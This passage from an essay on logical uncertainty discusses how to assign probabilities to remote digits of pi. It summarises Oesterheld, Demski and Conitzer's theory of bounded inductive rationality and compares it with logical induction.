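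The competitors don't have to wait for a slow process to settle their bets, but as with MacFie's use of the Brier score, someone has to choose a probability distribution over the questions. The choice is natural for a random number of a given length. But the 10^100th decimal of pi is a single question, and if the distribution always selects it, the best estimator is a program that already contains the answer.

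Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer deal with decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a series of choices, which may include bets on remote digits of pi. For each choice, efficient programs recommend options and promise certain rewards. The agent must keep testing every program's advice and follow the programs whose advice delivers the promised reward. If the digits look random to such programs, the agent learns to value a bet on them at its average payoff, which is 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on a 7. This theory connects credences to choices more directly than logical induction does, but it too describes what the agent learns over endlessly many decisions and doesn't settle how much it should pay for the first bet.
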